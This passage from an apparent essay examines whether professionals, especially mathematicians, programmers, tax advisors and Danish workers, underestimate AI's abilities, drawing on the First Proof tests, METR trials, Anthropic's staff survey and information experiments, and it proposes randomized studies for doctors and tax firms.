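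Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who was not on the team behind the test, said the models had done better than he expected but complained that they had produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Tamara Kolda, who contributed a lemma that two public models solved, noticed that both had used a published technique missing from her own proof. Neither model cited the source, so she had to track it down herself. She was increasingly impressed by the models but did not think they truly reason.

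Andrew Blumberg, another member of the team, told Columbia News in *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026) that he used AI for his bibliographies but not really for advanced mathematics, and that what the models could do would probably change quickly. Someone who adds that caveat is much less likely to be proved wrong than someone who gives the same low estimate without a date.

First Proof insisted on running the companies' models itself for its second round. Four AI teams attempted ten new problems, according to The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). In that article, Fields medalist Martin Hairer said that everybody was of course impressed, but that AI didn't always get things right.

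### A skeptical essay and the Riemann hypothesis

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the announcement shook the mathematical world. Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day using a public model, GPT-5.5 Pro, for routine work that used to take him weeks. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the best models were at least as good as a solid and tireless doctoral student in his area, and that most mathematicians didn't realize it.

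Saha's remark is an impression, not a survey finding. If he was right, most of a profession that could try the models at any time still had outdated beliefs about what they could do in the summer of 2026, so access alone had not corrected those beliefs.

*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay published in August on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It argued that AI's successes were either counterexamples, which are hard to find but sometimes easy to check, or new uses of known techniques that no expert had thought of applying. AI had not yet built a substantial new theory to solve a problem. The essay listed Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis among the recent results that showed both AI's abilities and its limits.

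The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct.

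The proof was an unusually clear test of beliefs because others could run the check without trusting Anthropic, and people could understand what had happened without any experience with chatbots. Anyone who still thought AI could help only with minor results had to change their mind. That included people who agreed with The Decoder, which had written in late summer that the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, among them the Riemann hypothesis, were as far out of reach for AI as for humans.

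The proof did not refute everything in the August essay. Alpöge said that he had guided the approach until, near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him, so a skeptic can still hold that AI needs an expert to choose the direction. A computer can certify that a proof is correct but not that its ideas are new, so mathematicians will have to read this one to find out whether it contains a new theory. The essay also predicted that AI would become capable of that kind of creativity, and its guess was "sooner rather than later". Its judgment may have been fair to the models of August, but a reader who took it as current in December would have been badly misinformed.

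### One mathematician's notes, a year apart

Most of this evidence comes from different people at different times. Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, is a rare exception because he wrote about how useful he found language models in August 2025 and again a year later. In the second note, *Large Language Models in Math* (Pixton, 2026), he writes that 2026 was the year in which some of his conversations with AI "crossed the line to become net positive for my mathematical understanding". This implies that earlier conversations had not, on balance, helped him understand mathematics, though AI was already useful to him in other ways. In August 2025, AI search quickly led him close to a construction that he would have had trouble finding with keywords.

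By August 2026 Pixton used AI fairly often but doubted that it sped up his research by more than about 15%. It wrote code and found papers for him, but these tasks had never taken much of his time. If they took 20% of it and AI cut that by two-thirds, he would do the same work in 87% of the time, a speedup of 15%. Most of his time goes on understanding the mathematics, where he found AI poor at explaining other people's papers but good at catching simple mistakes in his own reasoning.

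He had little success getting AI to solve his research problems. Many of them ask for a good formula or a useful description, and he thinks AI handles these less well than requests to prove or disprove a statement. He once asked a model for a proof and got one with four main steps. The first contained a small observation that was new to him, but the other three rested on sketchy or incorrect arguments. He spent a few days trying to repair them before he found a better argument himself. He later thought he should have noted the observation and ignored the rest.

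Pixton's beliefs about AI are up to date. He names the disproof of Erdős's conjecture as one of his two favorite AI results, and he says that such successes hide how rarely AI solves a problem that is known to be hard. He thinks AI can do a great deal but has changed his own work only a little, a view similar to that of the economists who expected rapid AI progress but modest growth. So hands-on use does not always make people enthusiastic, and a researcher who measured belief lag by asking mathematicians how much time AI saves them would wrongly count Pixton among the slowest to update.

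### Why mathematicians could learn quickly

Between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026, many mathematicians went from ignoring AI to worrying that it would take over their field. They learned quickly in part because they had direct access to the models, could test them on problems they knew well, and could check the answers.

Doctors and lawyers can't test AI on their own work as easily as mathematicians can, but the difference is smaller than it looks. A doctor who can't type a patient's details into a public chatbot can still test it on an invented patient. Hospitals also have many difficult problems whose answers have never appeared on the internet, which the First Proof team had to go to some trouble to find in mathematics. A hospital could take 50 old cases in which surgery or a biopsy eventually settled the diagnosis, remove everything that identifies the patients, and give a current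 model only what the doctors knew on the first day. A mathematician needs only a subscription to run a test, but in a hospital somebody has to give permission and set up a secure system, which is the main obstacle.

Lawyers could do something similar with appeals. They could give a model without web access the written arguments from a case decided after its training ended, and ask it to predict the outcome. The answers would be harder to interpret than a proof. If the judges split three to two, a model that gave the minority's answer has not necessarily made a mistake.

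Doctors and lawyers who use AI can quickly learn how good it is at the parts of their work where answers are easy to check. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, and a pathologist can usually tell whether a tumor is malignant. But doctors and lawyers can stay uncertain about how good AI is at the parts that call for the most judgment, because those answers are nearly impossible to check. A patient who recovers might have recovered sooner on another drug, and a lawyer can rarely know whether a well-drafted clause prevented a lawsuit.

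Mathematicians can't always check AI's work easily either. Mohammed Abouzaid, of the First Proof team, said the first round taught the team how hard it can be to tell whether an answer is correct. The models overstated results from the literature or made a crucial mistake that was hard to find in a long calculation. Pixton sometimes leaves a long AI proof unchecked because the question isn't important enough to justify the time. Lean can check a proof only when someone has also written it in Lean.

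Mathematics may also make the tool explanation look stronger than it is. If Karpathy is right that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers, mathematicians had more progress to notice than lawyers did.

### Accepting what AI can do and objecting to it

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medalists published a declaration about AI companies and mathematics. It came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026). The text, which one of the signatories posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), begins by accepting that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", although anyone who saw only the headlines might have taken the declaration for denial by an old guard.

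The medalists object to how companies use this ability. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives their reasons. Mathematicians value a famous problem largely because solving it usually takes new ideas, which others then simplify and teach. If companies treat the number of solved problems as a score to maximize, they may get the answers without the understanding. The medalists also complained that companies had rushed out results without writing them up properly or crediting earlier work, and worried about how students would learn if AI solved the problems that used to train them.

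Within a week the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The post includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thinks the objections "will not age well". Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he argues that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before, for instance when they accepted proofs by computer, and can do so again. His disagreement with the medalists is almost entirely about what mathematics is for, rather than what AI can do.

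The earlier *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, also accepted that AI might be changing the field and called for action on the problems this causes. More than 3,000 mathematicians have signed it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, is more reserved, arguing that machines now produce a real but narrow part of mathematics, and that this part was never the purpose of the work.

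Some of the gloomiest mathematicians are those most impressed by AI. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), worries that the field is in jeopardy. He loves to be the first to solve a hard problem, which is what AI now threatens to take from him. Timothy Gowers, another medalist, had GPT-5.6 Pro solve two problems at the first attempt after he had worked on each for some time. He was glad to have the answers but found it "not particularly pleasant", and fears that the mathematical literature could grow enormously while no community of people understands it any more. (Gowers did not sign the medalists' declaration, and published his reasons.)

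A survey of how these people feel about AI in mathematics would find a lot of hostility, which readers could mistake for ignorance of what it can do. The same mistake is easy to make about doctors and lawyers. A radiologists' union that opposes an AI system may think the system doesn't work, or may be fairly sure that it does.

### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Hands-on use did little to correct programmers' beliefs about how AI affected their speed in a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI.

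The developers in METR's study had everything that helped mathematicians learn. They chose their own tools, worked on projects they knew well and could run the code to see whether it worked. The economists and machine-learning researchers METR asked for forecasts were no more accurate than the developers, expecting AI to save nearly 40% of the time.

The programmers could see whether the code worked, but not how long the same task would have taken them without AI. A mathematician who asks a model for a proof also finds out fairly soon whether the proof is right, and so learns something about what AI can do. To learn how much AI helps her, she would have to do the same work twice, with and without AI, or flip a coin to decide when she may use it and record her hours. Hardly anyone does this. People who use AI every day can therefore judge what it can do fairly well, but they are poorly placed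 to judge how much it helps, which is a reason to treat Pixton's 15% with some caution too.

METR has since tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that ten of the original programmers now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, though the data were compatible with anything from 38% faster to 9% slower. Programmers new to the study were about 4% faster, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, so the trial missed the work on which AI may have helped most.

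The trial from early 2025 is still good evidence that people misjudge their own speed, but it is poor evidence of how much AI helps programmers now. A manager who cites it for that purpose at the end of 2026 holds a belief that is nearly two years out of date.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The people with the most hands-on experience of frontier models work at the companies that build them. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Of the adults who used AI at work, 26% said a task took a quarter of the time or less with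 AI, compared with 59% of the staff.

According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. The 1,334 staff answered an internal poll, which the researchers did not weight. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", and the researchers left those answers out.

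The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but differed about the future. This counts somewhat against the idea that poor tools keep people's beliefs out of date. If that were so, the gap should be widest on present abilities, which the staff can see for themselves. But the survey may have been too coarse to find such a gap. It asked about only eight tasks, ranging from writing everyday emails to making Nobel-level discoveries, and it excluded people who were unsure. People can also agree that AI writes good emails without having tried it.

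The other answers may not be the effect of using better AI, although Sacher and colleagues suggest that the groups experience AI's abilities differently. Nobody assigned people at random to work at Anthropic. Those who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply for a job there, and a company with a mission is more likely to hire them. Ryu, for example, used ChatGPT with great success before he took leave from his university to work at OpenAI. If a survey had reached him there, his optimism would have looked like a result of the job, even though he was optimistic before he joined.

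The odds of expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 are about 10 to 1 among Anthropic staff (91% to 9%) and 0.64 to 1 among adults (39% to 61%). If experience had no effect, an optimist would have to be about 16 times as likely as a doubter to end up at Anthropic to produce this gap. That is a large ratio, but it may be plausible for a company whose founders left their previous jobs because of their views on AI. Selection could easily explain a large part of the gap.

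The staff also have a financial interest in the answer, and it is uncomfortable to tell one's employer, even in a poll, that its product will disappoint. Unlike most people, they work at a company where much of the work is programming, which AI is especially good at, and they can use tools that the public can't. Finally, a claim that a task now takes a quarter of the time is the kind of estimate that the programmers in METR's trial got wrong.

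Beliefs can also change without any new experience of AI. Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September, and the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Sampling error would rarely produce such a difference in surveys of this size. Few Americans had probably started using much better tools in a month, but they may well have read about AI's latest results in mathematics. The same news could also have changed the beliefs of many mathematicians, who read it while they were trying out the models.

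### An experiment that would settle the question

Nobody has yet separated the effect of using current AI on professionals' beliefs from the effects of reading about it and of wanting to use it. An experiment could do so by randomly choosing which professionals get access.

Suppose researchers recruited several hundred hospital doctors and asked each to predict how many of 100 real, anonymized cases a current frontier model would diagnose correctly. They would already know the model's score, so they could measure how many points off each prediction was. They would then randomly assign the doctors to three groups. One would get the current model for three months, in a secure system where they could try it on old cases. Another would get the best model from a year earlier, without being told which model it was. The third would get no model until the study was over. At the end, all the doctors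 would make predictions for 100 new cases and for a model that was about to be released.

If the tool explanation is right, doctors with the current model should end up making the most accurate predictions, and doctors with the older one should predict scores that are too low. If all three groups improve equally, they probably learned from the news. The researchers could also ask everyone to predict how well AI would do on contracts or tax returns. A doctor who learned from three months of use that AI was good at medicine, but still underrated it at law, would need a different remedy from one who revised her view of AI in general.

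If predictions vary by about 20 points from one doctor to the next, the study would need about 256 doctors in each group (16 × (20 ÷ 5)²), or nearly 800 across three groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between any two. To measure the model's practical effect, the researchers could also randomly choose the days on which doctors may use it, and take the time spent from computer logs instead of asking the doctors.

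The hardest part would be keeping the third group away from AI. Doctors can buy a subscription to a frontier model themselves, and those who expect the most from it are the most likely to do so. The researchers could still compare the groups as originally assigned, but the measured difference would shrink as more doctors in the third group used a current model on their own. METR has already run into a version of this problem with programmers, which is a reason to run the experiment on doctors or lawyers soon.

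## Does better information change beliefs and conduct?

Telling professionals what AI can do is much cheaper than giving them a frontier model for three months. If specialists lag because they are misinformed, good information should change their beliefs. If wrong beliefs also keep them from using AI, the information should change what they do as well. Economists have tested the effect on beliefs among German tax advisors, and the effects on both beliefs and conduct among Danish workers.

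### Tax advisors and the official figures

*Beliefs about Bots* recruited tax advisors from Germany's official register between November 2024 and April 2025, using more than 80,000 email addresses. The final sample had 1,736 people, or about one for every 46 addresses. The average respondent was 51, three-quarters were self-employed, and the median firm had nine employees. The sample matched the profession fairly well in age, sex and region, though respondents may have been unusually interested in technology.

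Respondents estimated what percentage of the core activities in each of four occupations computers could take over as of 2024. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group saw only their own answers again. The other three groups also saw official estimates, either for the two less skilled occupations, the two more skilled ones, or all four. A short animation drew a line from each respondent's figure to the official one. Everyone then entered new estimates on a new screen and could not go back.

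The official estimates came from the Job-Futuromat, an online tool from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Almost everyone had guessed lower.

| Occupation | Official estimate | Respondents who guessed lower | Average rise after seeing all four estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
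| Tax advisor | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The 99.3% for clerks is less striking than it looks, because anyone who answered less than 100% counted as too low.

### How the researchers measured learning

The researchers assumed that people average their old belief with the new figure. If *a* is the learning rate, then

posterior = (1 − a) × prior + a × official figure

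An advisor with a learning rate of 0.25 who first estimates 22%, then sees the official figure of 62% for her occupation, revises her estimate to 0.75 × 22 + 0.25 × 62 = 32%. A colleague with the same learning rate who first estimates 50% revises his to 53%. He moves three points to her ten because his first estimate was closer to the official figure.

To estimate the learning rate for each occupation, the researchers fitted this equation:

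posterior = α + β × prior + δ × T + γ × (T × prior)

T is 1 for people who saw official figures and 0 for the control group. α and β describe how people answer the second time without the information. If they repeat their first answer, α is 0 and β is 1. δ is the number of points the information adds for someone whose first guess was 0%, and γ is the change in that addition for each extra point in the first guess. If people average as assumed, δ equals *a* times the official figure, and γ equals −*a*. In the example, δ is 15.5 and γ is −0.25, so the information adds 15.5 − 0.25 × 22 = 10 points, as before.

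The learning rate is therefore a slope. It is above zero only if people who started further below the official figure moved further.

For tax clerks, the results roughly fit this description. If an advisor first guesses that computers could do 40% of a clerk's work, the equation predicts that her second answer will be 42.9% without any information (7.5 + 0.886 × 40). Seeing all four official figures adds 17.1 − 0.12 × 40 = 12.3 points, bringing her to 55.2%. The information moves her about a fifth of the way from 40% to 100%, but the slope gives a learning rate of only 0.12. The two rates would agree if everyone averaged in the same way, so people evidently average differently.

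### Why beliefs rose while the learning rate was zero

For tax advisors, the respondents' own occupation, the researchers could not distinguish the learning rate from zero, and they describe beliefs about the occupation as largely unchanged. Yet the average estimate for tax advisors rose by 9.1 points. The two findings are compatible because estimates rose by about the same amount whatever people's initial estimate was. For people who saw all four figures, the table compares the rise given by the fitted equation with the rise that a learning rate of 0.25 would produce.

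| First guess for tax advisors | Rise due to the information | Rise if the learning rate were 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.9 points | 13.0 points |
| 25% | 8.7 points | 9.3 points |
| 50% | 10.1 points | 3.0 points |

People who guessed 50% were already close to the official 62% and should have moved least, but they moved slightly more than the others. The slope is therefore flat, even though people moved up by eight to ten points.

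Many respondents may have drawn the general conclusion that computers can do more of this work than they had thought, and raised all their estimates by about ten points. Or the people with the lowest guesses may have held them most firmly, and so closed a smaller share of the larger gap between their guesses and the information they received. Some may have raised their answers only because they thought they were expected to.

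Results from the groups that saw only half of the figures suggest that people responded more to the general message than to the figure for a particular occupation. Among people who first guessed 25% for tax advisors, those who saw the official figure for advisors raised their estimate by about five points, while those who saw figures only for clerks and assistants raised it by about seven. The gap was larger for clerks. Among people who first guessed 40%, those who saw the official figure of 100% for clerks raised their estimate by about four points, while those who saw figures only for advisors and auditors raised it by about 13. Employers of clerks may have found 100% absurd. The figure of 62% for their own job was perhaps easier to believe, and it implied a higher figure for simpler work.

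Tax advisors' learning rate of zero for their own occupation looks like the professional pride that some critics suspect. The rate of 0.14 for auditors also fits that explanation, since their work is about as skilled but few respondents were auditors. But the estimate for tax advisors is imprecise, and a rate of 0.12, the same as for clerks, is just within its margin of error. The size of the updates is also evidence against pride. An advisor who first guessed 25% for her own job raised her estimate by 8.7 points out of a possible 37, or 23%, slightly more than the fifth of the way she moved on clerks. If advisors were defending their own status, they should have moved much less on their own job than on their employees' jobs.

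### Were the advisors wrong, or the official figures?

The advisors' guesses are underestimates only if the official figures are right. For those figures, experts list an occupation's core tasks and decide whether a computer, or a machine that it controls, could do each one fully automatically with current technology. The score is the share of tasks that get a yes, and every task counts equally, however long it takes. If tax advisors had 13 core tasks and eight got a yes, the score would be 62%, and changing the answer for one task would move it by about eight points. If those eight tasks took up only a third of the week, an advisor who was thinking about her hours would answer 33%, even if she agreed with the experts about every task.

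The score also leaves out how good the automatic result is, what it costs and who is responsible for mistakes. It doesn't mainly measure recent AI, either. The researchers defend the 100% for tax clerks by pointing out that ordinary accounting software already supported the clerks' bookkeeping, payroll and VAT work before generative AI.

A figure of 100% is hard to reconcile with the job market. In 2023 Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so firms had a strong reason to automate the work if they could. Many respondents said they still hire clerks because tax advice is a "people's business". Some clients, for example, hand over a shoebox of the year's receipts for someone to sort. The researchers warn that the Job-Futuromat measures technical feasibility and doesn't predict what firms will do.

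The advisors may still have been wrong. They ranked the four occupations in the same order as the official figures, so they probably had in mind something similar to what those figures measure. But more than two-thirds of the smallest firms never used generative AI, so many of the guesses rested on little experience of it. The guesses also date from late 2024, and AI has since become much better at professional tasks, as the GDPval results showed. An advisor who said 25% then may have been about right, but if she still believes it, she is probably far too low.

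The German experiment is therefore good evidence that a profession's beliefs respond to information, but weaker evidence of how far those beliefs lagged behind what AI could do. To measure the lag, researchers would have to give an AI real tax returns and count its mistakes.

### What the tax advisors planned to do

The information made no detectable difference to how many people the firms planned to hire or dismiss over the next three years. The researchers also matched respondents to job advertisements from April to August 2025. About 1.3% of firms in the control group had advertised a vacancy. The estimated effect of the information was an increase of 0.15 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.19 to +0.50. The researchers think this excludes even moderate effects, but an increase of 0.50 points, the top of that range, would mean over a third more firms advertising.

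Advisors who raised their estimates became more interested in AI. The share who planned to adopt AI tools rose by 9.4 points from 71%, and the share who planned further training for their staff rose by about five points from 76%. They expected profits to grow by an extra 2.6 percentage points and wages by only 0.3. A government fee schedule fixes the price of many tax services in Germany, so a firm that works faster keeps most of the gain. Lawyers who bill by the hour have less reason to welcome the same information.

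But these were only intentions, which respondents stated soon after seeing the figures, in a survey that typically took less than 12 minutes. The researchers didn't observe adoption. Their closest measure was whether people who hadn't heard of AI tools for tax work clicked a link to information about them. Seeing the official figures raised the share who clicked by 2.4 percentage points, from 81%.

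### Danish workers and ChatGPT

The Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard followed up to ask what people had done. For *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), they and the national statistics office invited 100,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, lawyers, financial advisors, teachers and programmers, to take a survey. About 18,000 completed it between November 2023 and January 2024.

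Each worker considered six tasks from their occupation, such as writing columns or scripts for a journalist. For each, they judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average colleague needed without making the work worse. Humlum and Vestergaard had expert ratings of the same tasks, based on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. An AI model produced the first set of these ratings. The researchers then rated the tasks themselves, agreed with the model on all 66, and checked the results with industry specialists in Denmark. As in the German experiment, the benchmark was a judgment rather than a measurement of workers' time.

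About 6,000 randomly chosen workers saw their answers next to the expert ratings, with a sentence or two explaining each rating. A control group of about the same size saw only their own answers. Both groups then estimated how much time ChatGPT could save them personally.

The information closed 14.9% of the gap between workers' and experts' estimates. Suppose the experts thought ChatGPT could halve the time for five of a worker's six tasks, and she thought it could do so for two. The gap is 50 percentage points, and the information closes about 7.5 of them. But it also lowered every worker's estimate by about two points, so hers rises by only about five. A worker who disagreed with the experts about only one task would hardly change her estimate. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may have thought technology experts were too optimistic.

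The change of question may also have lowered the estimates. Workers first judged the average colleague and then themselves, so an accountant could accept what the experts said about accountants in general and still think she was too good at the task to gain much. On average, workers thought ChatGPT could halve the time for 37% of an average colleague's tasks but only 32% of their own. The main reasons they gave were their own level of expertise and worry about wrong answers. This mild discounting of evidence about their own work may be justified, because other experiments have found that ChatGPT helps less experienced people more.

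### Two weeks later

In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, the published version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard report that about 4,000 people from the two groups answered a second survey two weeks after the first. More than half of the change in beliefs had lasted. But the workers who had seen the expert ratings had not used ChatGPT for a larger share of their tasks than the control group, which had used it for 7.9%.

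The experiment was too small to show that information has no effect on behavior. In the control group, workers whose first estimate was ten points higher used ChatGPT for about one percentage point more of their tasks. If beliefs cause use at that rate, the 7.5-point change in the example above would raise use by about 0.8 points. The experiment can't rule out an effect that small, because its estimate of the effect on use had a margin of error of nearly two points in either direction. It does show that a page of expert ratings doesn't lead large numbers of people to start using ChatGPT.

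The survey's evidence about why people didn't use ChatGPT is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the information treatment. Workers who had never used ChatGPT thought it could halve the time for 30.6% of their tasks. Those who had used it, in its GPT-3.5 version, were more certain but put the share only slightly higher, at 32.6%. Of the tasks where they expected to save that much time, workers who had tried ChatGPT intended to use it for only 36% over the next two weeks, though they didn't expect to do some of the others at all. For workers who had never tried it, the figure was 3.3%. These workers had a use lag by their own estimates, even if their beliefs about ChatGPT were correct.

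When Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers what held them back from using the technology, 43% said they needed training and 35% said their employer restricted its use. Restrictions held back 55% of financial advisors and 50% of legal professionals, who handle confidential information, but only 6% of teachers, 64% of whom said they needed training. Fewer than one worker in ten mentioned fear of being replaced or of becoming dependent on the technology, though people may be reluctant to admit to either.

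Some of the demand for training was probably not urgent. Humlum and Vestergaard offered information sheets on how to use ChatGPT for the worker's own tasks. In the control group, 55% signed up and 18% opened the material. Among people who believed that ChatGPT would save them time but didn't plan to use it, 51% of those who had never tried it gave a lack of training as the reason, compared with 13% of those who had. Some of the people who said they needed a course may only have needed to try the tool briefly.

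The Danish results mostly support the view that institutions slow the use of AI. They provide little evidence on whether old tools distort beliefs, because the experts rated the same free model that most workers had access to. Two weeks is also very little time for an employee to persuade a bank to lift a ban.

### When employers encourage use

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports on the pair's second survey, run in late 2024 with 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% did so daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily.

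This difference is much larger than any information experiment has produced, but workers were not randomly assigned to employers. Companies that promote chatbots may employ people who would have used them anyway, or may do work that suits chatbots better. The pattern does match what workers said a year earlier, when they blamed restrictions and lack of training.

Employers may also be better placed than experts to reach people who hesitate to use AI. In the first experiment, the information closed 22% of the gap for women and 9% for men, but women's use didn't rise, and the difference between the sexes had disappeared two weeks later. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, Humlum and Vestergaard found that employer investment narrowed demographic gaps in chatbot use.

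Higher use had little measurable effect on pay or hours. In the workplaces with all three kinds of support, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. Yet workers who had adopted chatbots earned no more and worked no fewer recorded hours than similar workers who hadn't, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks. A cautious professional who expected chatbots to become popular without changing pay or hours would have been right about Denmark up to the end of 2024.

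### Who receives the information

Most Danish respondents were employees, while most of the German tax advisors ran their own firms. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) suggests that this difference may matter. Menkhoff gave randomly chosen German firms information on documented productivity gains from AI and on how many firms in their industry used it. The information raised respondents' beliefs about AI's potential. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the survey respondent had a lot of authority over decisions.

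Conduct changed in Menkhoff's study but not in the Danish one, which could be because the studies gave the information to different people or because the researchers waited for different lengths of time. Menkhoff's result makes the tax advisors' plans more believable, since a self-employed advisor can buy the software herself. It also fits the institutional view, because information changed conduct where recipients could act on it.

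People can also respond weakly to information about AI when their own job isn't in question. In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) surveyed full-time employees in Japan and the United States in May and June 2024. They told some that AI could replace 14% of current jobs and others that it could replace 47%, then asked them to forecast job replacement in society as a whole. Japanese respondents moved their ten-year forecasts about 11% of the way towards the figure they were given, and Americans moved theirs 7%. That forecast didn't change for 59% of Japanese respondents and 46% of Americans. Americans who were confident in their first answer moved less. A higher forecast made Japanese respondents, but not Americans, more willing to use AI at work.

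Professional pride can't easily explain this, because the question wasn't about the respondents' own work. Respondents also had good reason not to change their beliefs much. The 47% figure came from a 2017 study of automation, which predates chatbots. Both estimates were of jobs "exposed" to automation, but the researchers changed the word to "replaced" because they thought it clearer. They didn't tell respondents where the figures came from or which year they referred to. Someone who ignored the 47% was probably reasoning better than someone who adopted it, but would have had a lower learning rate.

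### What a better experiment would add

These experiments mostly gave people a number that someone else had worked out. People might trust a result from their own cases more, and it would avoid the dispute over the official figures. Researchers could ask each tax firm for 30 old returns that the tax office has already accepted, with the clients' names removed. The advisor would predict how many of them a current frontier model could prepare without a serious error. The model would then prepare all 30, and the advisor would mark them mixed in with returns prepared by people, without knowing which were which. An accepted return isn't always the best one for the client, but the advisor could judge that herself.

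To separate belief lag from use lag, the researchers would randomly choose half the firms to get this demonstration. Independently, they would randomly choose half to get a secure AI tool, clear permission to use it on client data and a day of training. After a year, they would measure use in the four resulting groups from the software's logs. If the demonstration alone raised use, wrong beliefs were holding the firms back. If the tool and training raised it without the demonstration, the obstacles were practical. If only firms that got both used AI much more, both problems were present and fixing one was not enough. The researchers should also record how long returns took and how many errors the tax office found, because the cautious may be right that higher use changes little.

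If half of the firms used AI regularly, the study would need about 400 firms in each group (16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.1²) to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups. The total for four groups, 1,600, is close to the size of the German sample. But only about one in 46 advisors ended up in that sample, even though the survey took about 12 minutes, and preparing 30 old returns is far more work. The researchers would probably need to recruit through a professional chamber or pay the firms.

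*An Experiment on AI Adoption*, a registered plan for an information experiment, includes a follow-up a year later, asking some firms whether learning how many others used AI affected their own adoption. Over a year, even an accurate demonstration would go out of date, so the researchers should ask advisors for a new prediction whenever a much better model comes out and compare it with that model's score on fresh returns. If advisors who saw the demonstration predict later models' scores better than the others do, they have learned how to judge AI. If they still rely on the first result, they will need another demonstration every few months.
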